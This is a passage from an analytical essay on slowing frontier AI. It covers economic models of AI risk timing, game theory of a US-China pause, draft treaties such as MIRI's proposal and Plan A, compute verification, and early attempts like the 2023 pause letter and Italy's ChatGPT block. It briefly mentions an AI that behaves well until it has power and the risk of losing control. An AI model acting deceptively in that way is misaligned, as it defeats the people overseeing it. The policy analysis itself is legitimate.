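Critics also complain that limits entrench the people who set them. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives several examples. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for the ban. In the United States, the music and film industries backed bills to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder. A limit on AI training might similarly protect whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect. The political version of this worry is more serious. Jonas doubted that democracies could impose enough restraint and discussed the advantages of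 autocracy. Illich, by contrast, wanted limits because he thought powerful tools put ordinary people at the mercy of experts.

This is a good reason to look closely at who proposes a limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is wrong. Canada's ban on margarine was bad policy because margarine was harmless. If margarine had been poisonous, the ban would have been right, however much dairy farmers gained from it.

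Sandberg doubts that bans on dangerous technologies can last forever if the technologies are cheap and easy to hide. He would rather speed up technologies that protect people, so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. For example, if doctors had developed vaccines before Europeans began crossing the Atlantic, the epidemics that devastated the Americas might never have happened. On this view, how much a delay helps depends on what people do with the time.

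### Jones's dilemma

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) reduced the problem to choosing how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. If humanity survives until society switches the AI off, people keep their higher standard of living permanently.

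The decision depends on how much people value being alive compared with what they consume. American studies value a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. Running the AI for a year brings a gain of 10%, which is more than the 6% loss, so society should start running it.

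It should not run the AI for ever, though, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Write g for the growth rate, δ for the yearly risk, c for consumption and u(c) for the well-being it brings. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Society wants to maximise survival multiplied by well-being. Setting the derivative to zero gives

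u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. So society should stop the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six now.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth, which economists measure with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If today's consumption counts as 1, the two cases work out like this:

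- **Coefficient of 1.** Well-being is 6 + ln(c), and this is also the value of a year of life. It reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, so consumption has to rise about 55-fold. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- **Coefficient of 2.** Well-being is 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of only 57%. This takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

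Jones's published figures follow exactly from these assumptions. With a coefficient of 3, the best run is 2.4 years and the risk about 2%.

The answer changes so much because in the second case well-being can never exceed 7. It stands at 6 today, so infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth, while extinction would eliminate all of it. Even the best run raises expected well-being by little more than 1%. In the first case well-being has no ceiling, so there is always more to gain by taking a risk. A society with log utility would therefore accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth, which Jones finds unappealing. Economists also often use coefficients above 1 for other purposes.

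The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2%, running the AI for a year brings a loss worth 12% of consumption and a gain worth 10%, so society should never start, whatever the coefficient. The loss and gain are equal at a risk of about 1.7%.

Jones then considers AI that also helps people live longer. In this second model, society takes the risk once, when it adopts the AI, and the economy would grow at 2% a year without it. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting if life expectancy stays at 100 years and if it rises to 200.

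| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For cautious people, doubling the length of life is worth far more than unlimited money. People soon have enough possessions, but in this model each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before, and years of life are what AI puts at risk.

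Giving more weight to future people lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the only benefit is infinite wealth, but raises it from 30% to 91% if people also live longer, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from assuming a fixed birth rate, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster. In a simpler model where the number of births stays constant and lifespans double, Jones still finds an acceptable risk of 50%.

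Jonas would have rejected this conclusion because the model, as Jones concedes, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because extinction would also prevent everything that would have come afterwards.

The model also leaves out safety research, which might lower the risk enough to make waiting worthwhile. Houlden's extension of *'The AI Dilemma'* added the option to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had invalidated the results on pauses, and that in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases. Because the results change so easily, they are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for setting a date.

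### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The society in Jones's model knows the risk and only has to decide whether to take it, but real societies learn about a technology as they go. If a decision is hard to undo, waiting keeps both choices open until people know more. Economists call the value of keeping them open "option value".

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new, faster-growing technology. There is a 20% chance that the technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. By their formula, the chance that the technology has disastrous uses falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. In this model, society does best to start with the industries where a disaster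 would do least harm and add the others as its confidence grows.

In their worked example, adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. They explain that the more capable technology should be adopted more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters little to a society with a very rich future. In industries where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, the more capable technology should be adopted faster. Left alone, companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm. A government could tax its use industry by industry, or keep it out of the most dangerous industries until a set date.

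The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight. They rest on growth forecasts from 2023, and the mathematics works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future. That rate is 4% in the example, so the mathematics cannot be applied to the 10% growth in Jones's model. A more important assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology.

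Gans assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only through use and that wider use reveals it sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a one in three chance of also doing damage of 3. On average it is worth nothing. If people can withdraw it, they should still adopt it everywhere immediately, because they will then know for certain whether it is harmful and can keep or drop it in the second period. If they can never withdraw it, they should adopt it in half the economy, which gives them an even chance of spotting any damage and limits the damage they would be unable to stop.

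When a technology can be withdrawn, it may even be worth trying one that people expect to lose from at first. If the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, the experiment above pays off until the chance of harm reaches 49%, compared with 33% if nobody learned anything. (The January 2024 draft prints a threshold with a sign error, which would make it higher; this one follows from the payoffs in the draft's own proof.)

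Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a procedure for learning by doing. A regulator either allows a system's release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, after which it approves or withdraws the system. They prefer this to a tax because developers tend to be more optimistic than the public about harm. A regulator cannot see what a developer believes, so it cannot work out how large a tax would change the developer's decision. They regard Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as such a trial.

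AI developers seem to learn in both ways. Researchers learned something from the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident that they would not have learned by waiting, and the incident did little harm. A small trial will reveal many bugs and some kinds of fraud. It is much less likely to reveal a danger that appears only when millions of copies interact, or a model that behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise. If the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe, it will be too late for anyone to use the lesson.

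Whether anyone can withdraw an AI model depends on how the company released it. A company can switch off a model that runs only in its own data centres, although customers may already depend on it. Nobody can recall a model whose files the public has downloaded.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model combines the two kinds of learning: a company learns about a technology both from scaling it up and from the passage of time. The technology may turn out to be good or bad for society. At each date the company decides how far to scale it up, and it can never scale back. The regulator knows less than the company and is unsure how strongly the company favours its own gains over harm to the public.

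They prove that no policy gives society a better guarantee in the worst case than an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

The intuition behind the proof is that the company is keener to scale up than society is, because it takes more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. If even this company holds back, it has probably learned something bad, and society gains from its caution. If the company scales up to the ceiling, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. Either way, the public does at least as well as it would under direct control by the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of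 levels, this is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. That makes the policy credible, since a company gains nothing by waiting for the government to change its mind.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can scale a technology back. This assumption makes going too fast so harmful, and it means that keeping the scale low today preserves the option of stopping later. If society could easily reverse a mistake, Gans's case for bold experiments would be much stronger. The history of withdrawals suggests that irreversibility is a reasonable assumption for a technology that people rely on and have no substitute for, but less reasonable for one in limited use. The proof also assumes a single company with no rivals, which knows at least as much as the regulator and is never the more cautious of the two, and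 a regulator that can measure scale and enforce the ceiling without fail.

The theorem also doesn't determine how high the ceiling should be. It could stay at today's level for years, which would be a pause, or be so high that no company ever reached it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that choice to democratic debate. They say that, with hindsight, the 2023 call for a six-month pause "seems premature", because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and scaling up has taught people a great deal. But these good results don't prove that the risk of continuing was worth taking.

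### The danger of standing still

All of these models treat life without the new technology as safe, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it isn't if dangerous technologies already exist. They call the risk of remaining in a dangerous situation "state risk" and the risk of taking each new step "transition risk".

Suppose that existing weapons carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year until somebody invents a reliable defence. If that takes a century, the total risk is about 10%. If faster progress brings the defence in 50 years, the total is about 5%. In this example, slowing all research for the sake of safety doubles the risk. Transition risk, however, comes from the steps needed to make progress. If progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the total is about 10% whether they take ten years or a hundred.

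Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that hurrying can increase transition risk if running two experiments at once is more than twice as dangerous as running one. Stopping for ever can also lower transition risk, by avoiding the most advanced experiments. But they find that as long as any state risk remains, total risk is lowest at a growth rate above zero, and possibly a high one. Growth also makes societies richer, and therefore willing to spend more on safety, so danger may rise for a while and then fall.

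This is a strong argument against slowing technology in general but a weaker one against slowing AI. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) say that their result concerns an acceleration that affects all sectors alike. A government could accept that result and still slow the training of frontier models while speeding up work on vaccines and computer security, much as Sandberg recommends. Slowing AI would delay those defences if AI is the quickest route to them. But if AI is itself the most dangerous experiment, developing it faster does not reduce that part of the risk.

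The argument also assumes that societies choose sensible safety policies. In remarks that a commenter quoted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman criticised the 2020 version for treating safety policy as a single decision in which the whole world weighs consumption against danger. Real governments might grow rich and still neglect a danger they expect others to deal with.

### Bostrom on when to launch

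The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about the technology, so his 2026 paper surprised many of them. In it, he argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, human mortality, than like Russian roulette. In Jonas's terms, he regards AI as a rescue.

He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would therefore lengthen the average life if the risk of extinction were below 97%, since even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

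That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. His assumptions allow a rough calculation. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. Suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk every year. At a risk of 50%, a year of research lowers it by five percentage points, which far outweighs the deaths. At about 20%, a year of research lowers it by only two points, which roughly equals the chance of survival lost to ordinary deaths, so it is time to launch. Getting from 50% to 20% takes about nine years. Most of the delays Bostrom himself calculates are also under ten years. The best delay is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

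He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using the system widely. If tests keep going badly, the pause should last longer. His reasoning is similar to that behind Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. The waits that AI companies have adopted so far are much shorter than the pauses he describes.

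A weakness of this plan is that, in Bostrom's model, the risk of AI catastrophe comes from the launch. The Hugging Face incident suggests that a system powerful enough to justify a pause might do damage during the pause. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The other large limitation is that he deliberately counts only people who are alive now. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he had meant to analyse the question for future generations too but set it aside, and that other important factors would affect the best date. In a 2003 paper, he had shown that even very long delays can be right for future generations if they make extinction less likely. Quoting the 97% as his overall verdict would therefore be a mistake.

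Even people alive today want more than a long life. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for one's children does favour waiting, but concern for one's parents favours hurrying. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who compared AI development to driving in fog, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counts the paper as an example of it. He holds this view at 58, although by Bostrom's figures older people have the most to gain from an early launch.

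### What such models cannot settle

None of this work can establish how likely disaster is. Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". In his model, raising the risk from 1% to 2% cuts the time society should use AI from 40 years to zero. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than one percentage point.

We also don't know how well-being behaves at 55 times today's consumption, because no society has lived at that level. Economists estimate the coefficient of risk aversion from much smaller choices, such as how people save and insure themselves. The estimates are reasonably good in that range, but applying them to a world of extreme wealth is a guess.

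Jones's and Bostrom's models also include only futures in which people either die or live better than now. People might instead survive and grow rich but lose their say in how society works. Butler's professor and Illich worried about something like this, yet in both models it would count as a success.

People who agreed on every number in these models could still want different dates. Jones notes that the poor have more reason to gamble than the rich, because they have more to gain from growth and less to lose. Bostrom makes a similar point about the old and sick compared with the young and healthy. An economist can average their interests only after somebody decides how much each person counts, and whether people not yet born count at all. The models also assume a single planner or regulator whom everyone obeys, and no such authority exists for AI.

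## Whether rival states and companies could pause together

The United States and China may each fear that slowing down would let the other take the lead, since nobody governs both. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this fear rules out a joint pause. That depends on how dangerous each side thinks the race is, and on whether each could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

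### The race as a game

Suppose a leading country and a following one must each decide whether to pause frontier AI or race ahead. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the four possible outcomes these scores:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader races** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

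The scores come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. A country that races alone gets all of the control; otherwise each country expects half. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's score, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all the benefits is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

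With these scores, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings it 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who dismiss a joint pause as unrealistic usually have something like it in mind.

But the dilemma disappears if the numbers change in plausible ways. If a lone racer had more than a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe, beating a paused rival would be worth less than pausing together, so each country would pause if it trusted the other to do so. If a race between both had more than a 53% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country would do better to pause even while its rival raced. The result also depends on the value of control, which Gan sets at four times the value of survival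 without control. If control were worth less than twice as much, neither country would want to race at all. Gan says that no evidence guides these values, so the table only illustrates the problem.

Companies face a similar dilemma over profit, but a government can change their incentives by punishing those that race. Nobody can do that to the United States and China, so the dilemma between states is harder to resolve.

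### When a moratorium would serve both

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives how much a state must fear losing control of AI before it prefers to pause. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but anyone can check their algebra.

In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W measures how much winning matters. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. Racing improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The smaller σ is, the more a small advantage improves those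 odds.

If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If its rival races, the state still prefers to pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below the lower threshold, and each pauses above the upper one whatever the other does. In between, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will pause only if it expects the other to. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is unsure of winning has less reason to risk racing.

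A C of 1.6 means that the loss from a safe defeat to losing control is 1.6 times as large as the gain from a safe defeat to a safe victory. A government that thought superintelligence might kill all its citizens should pass that threshold easily. It would then need to trust its rival or be able to check on it.

The country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten when both countries make the same choice, it will pause alone once C reaches about 1. The laggard won't join until C reaches about 3.7, because a joint pause leaves it with a one in ten chance of winning. It would gain much more from a deal that promised it a draw.

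The weakest assumption is that pausing removes all the danger. In the model, a state that pauses can still win by eventually building superintelligence with no risk. If a pause left a 5% risk, the lower threshold for evenly matched states would rise from 1.6 to about 2. Roussel and colleagues also let the states choose only once, and they expect adding more players would make a pause harder.

They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how a president would weigh that fear against the chance of winning. Trump's remark that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" suggests a W close to 1.

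### What one country can gain alone

A leader that stops alone has some time before its rival catches up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States would have around six months. In Gan's calibration, a rival that is six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and soon runs out of discoveries to copy once the leader stops.

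There are other reasons to think that the United States can slow down without falling behind China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, although this advantage could shrink if export controls fail. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that slower progress on the most advanced American models would slow China too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and to steal.

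The measures that Amodei and Anthropic have proposed or adopted are much milder than a halt. The main one is a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model in its own research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated on 1 December how much time such measures would gain. A day later Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed.

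| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the model behind this estimate probably understates the delay slightly.

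The delays are short because researchers keep working during a waiting period with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A wait can still delay progress by more than its own length, because each new model starts helping with research late, which makes the next one late too. When a company postpones only pretraining, its researchers can use the chips for other experiments. A limit on research computing slows research more because it cuts the experiments themselves. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company without the cap, the share is 64%.

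Lifland attaches "high uncertainty" to the figures for the longer wait, which are medians of very wide distributions. The figures also rest on the generous assumption that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same forecasting model, so they are not an independent check. Gan reports that the model's median forecasts for the step from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes experts in every field range from 9 to 18 months, but that there is a one in ten chance of the step taking longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. The ranking of the measures is therefore more trustworthy than the number of days.

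None of the waiting periods is nearly as long as the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks even that would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so the AI Futures Project wants an international deal.

### Two draft agreements

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted an agreement that would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety research needs, perhaps decades. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover new models of a size that companies were already training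 in 2025. People could still use existing models.

To enforce this, the draft would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run continuously for roughly two to four years to reach the upper limit. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier, and it relies on interviews and protection for whistleblowers to check compliance. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Its members could impose sanctions for violations and, if those failed, disrupt the offending project.

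Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, allows much more AI. *AI 2040* calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but in 2029 the United States and China agree to prevent a race. They take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. In the early 2030s they let AI improve under a shared ceiling, which they raise together. In 2035 they pause development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. For the next five years, closely guarded AI systems work on making their successors safe, and development restarts in 2040.

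Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might agree because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. A laggard in Roussel's model needs this kind of offer. Alexander says the pause can't last for generations because treaties break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years.

It's less clear how the two governments would settle a disagreement. A critical reply, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. If American inspectors thought a model was safe enough to raise the ceiling and Chinese inspectors didn't, inspection alone couldn't settle whether to raise it.

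Both plans also give two governments a great deal of power over everyone else. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more. In Plan A other countries share the benefits but, as Alexander describes it, don't quite get a vote. Plan A's main safeguard is to let outsiders see how companies train their models and what goes into them. In 2040 humans give AI systems they have come to trust the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. An uncontrolled race could also concentrate power, perhaps in a single company. But a halt lasting decades must be enforced throughout, and neither plan can guarantee who will govern the United States or China during that time.

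### Cheating and how to detect it

Inspectors would have to establish that known data centres are doing only what their owners declare, and that there are no secret ones. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the things inspectors could check now or soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes methods that countries could use immediately, such as counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive but need more development.

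Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In supplements to their proposal for research caps, Dean and Larsen argue that auditors could measure, to within about 6%, how a company divides its computing, even if the company tried to mislead them. That would be accurate enough for a 15% cap but would leave some room for cheating. Military sites are harder still to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks countries could verify several kinds of agreement but expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on AI in weapons.

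A government might also hide chips before inspectors arrive. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, partly because there are sales records and partly because the largest data centres are the size of small cities. According to Alexander, the project calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project says that many of its team had different intuitions about secret programmes and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

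### How long a country has to respond

Detecting a violation helps only if the honest country still has time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind when a joint pause begins, and then secretly resumes work, needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The gap between them has not changed, but computing power in the model has kept doubling every six months, so the secret programme moves faster.

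In the payoff table, a country that cheats scores 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. Honest pausing scores 2.5, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. Inspectors can reach that level with little effort if they have 12 months, but they must search much harder if they have six. Each country scores 1.5 more in a joint pause than in a race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its score by more than 1.5.

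| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 in month 18.9, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile from then on. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until at least month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If a response took two months to organise, the agreement would stop being worthwhile in month 10.9. If both countries promised to do the same safety research, with checks, it would stay worthwhile until month 25.5. Countries with equal computing power have less time. A follower that matches the leader's computing power but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at Gan's standard monitoring cost.

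Fear of catastrophe can even weaken an agreement. Gan also tried a much higher risk, with an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. A leader that discovers cheating would then rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to restart it becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. The agreement then holds until month 10.4.

Plan A's pause lasts five years, far longer than any of these dates allow. But the estimates conflict less than they seem to. Gan's follower has research capacity worth only 1.7% of the leader's computing, and it can catch up within a year because it mostly copies. A secret project under Plan A would have to pull far ahead with nobody to copy. Gan also assumes that falling behind temporarily is a disaster. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone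 first after the pause ends. The window is shrinking because computing power is growing, so an agreement to limit chip production would make it shrink more slowly.

Growing stocks of chips also raise the fear of a burst of progress when the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that this happens only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the limits and progress can return to where it would otherwise have been. Raising a ceiling in steps, as Plan A does, is therefore a sensible precaution. Even a burst wouldn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a pause. In Gan's simulations, a two-year joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though development restarts with far more computing power, because both countries have spent the time on safety research. This assumes that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. If it can't, the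 chance falls only from 99% to 79%.

### The option of stopping later

Many governments would prefer to wait and see. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) asks whether they could still stop AI if they later decided to. The paper lists 15 ways governments could lose this ability, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

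Smuggled chips don't appear in sales records, and small countries are buying more chips every year. A government that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips before it starts, so even talk of an agreement could make the agreement harder to enforce. Barnett thinks that keeping chip production in a few factories would be considerably easier than tracing chips already sold.

Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Barnett cites estimates suggesting that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that needs 10^24 operations today would then need only 10^22, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring, in about four years at the slowest rate and just over a year at the fastest. Limits on computing should slow this down, since researchers need computing to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.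 In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing also halves the growth in the length of the tasks that AI can do. The model excludes by assumption the possibility that AI improves its own software without needing more chips.

MIRI would therefore restrict research as well as computing. Plan A tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms but makes research public. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement instead wanted penalties for spreading new ideas. Another commenter replied that if only Washington and Beijing knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. Secrecy wouldn't keep the agreement between the two governments stable, even if it kept such an algorithm from everyone else.

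Trained models may be the hardest thing to take back. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Barnett concludes that governments must stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

The paper gives no dates or probabilities, and Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Its case for cheap precautions is still strong, because tracking chips costs little compared with a halt and would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down. The case that there is still time is weaker. Barnett defines a model as already too dangerous if it can substantially help to build a catastrophic successor. MIRI's draft assumes that today's models are safe and would let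 people keep using them, but Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in June.

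## What has been done to slow AI so far

No government has signed anything like MIRI's draft or Plan A. Since 2023, attempts to slow AI have consisted of open letters, company promises, a few halts lasting days or weeks, and laws that mostly require companies to publish and report information.

### The six-month letter and the Italian block

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

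No major developer stopped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He may be right about research on the models themselves, but the pause proposed in the letter was also meant to give people time to work out how to govern AI, which didn't require better models. More than three years after the letter, employees of the leading companies were still complaining that the world had no tools for slowing AI down.

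In the week the letter appeared, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It suspected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information, and it objected that ChatGPT didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and brought it back four weeks later with a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for people who didn't want the company to train on their data. The regulator had asked for much less than the letter's 30,000 signatories, but it had legal powers and got more out of OpenAI than they did.

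The block also created a natural experiment, because Italy lost ChatGPT overnight while its neighbours kept it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days, to separate the effect of the block from any Europe-wide slowdown. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

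Programmers seem to have recovered by bypassing the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other countries that had matched it before the block. Using data on Google searches and on traffic over Tor, a network that hides a user's location, they found that Italians' use of tools for bypassing it rose significantly relative to this comparison group.

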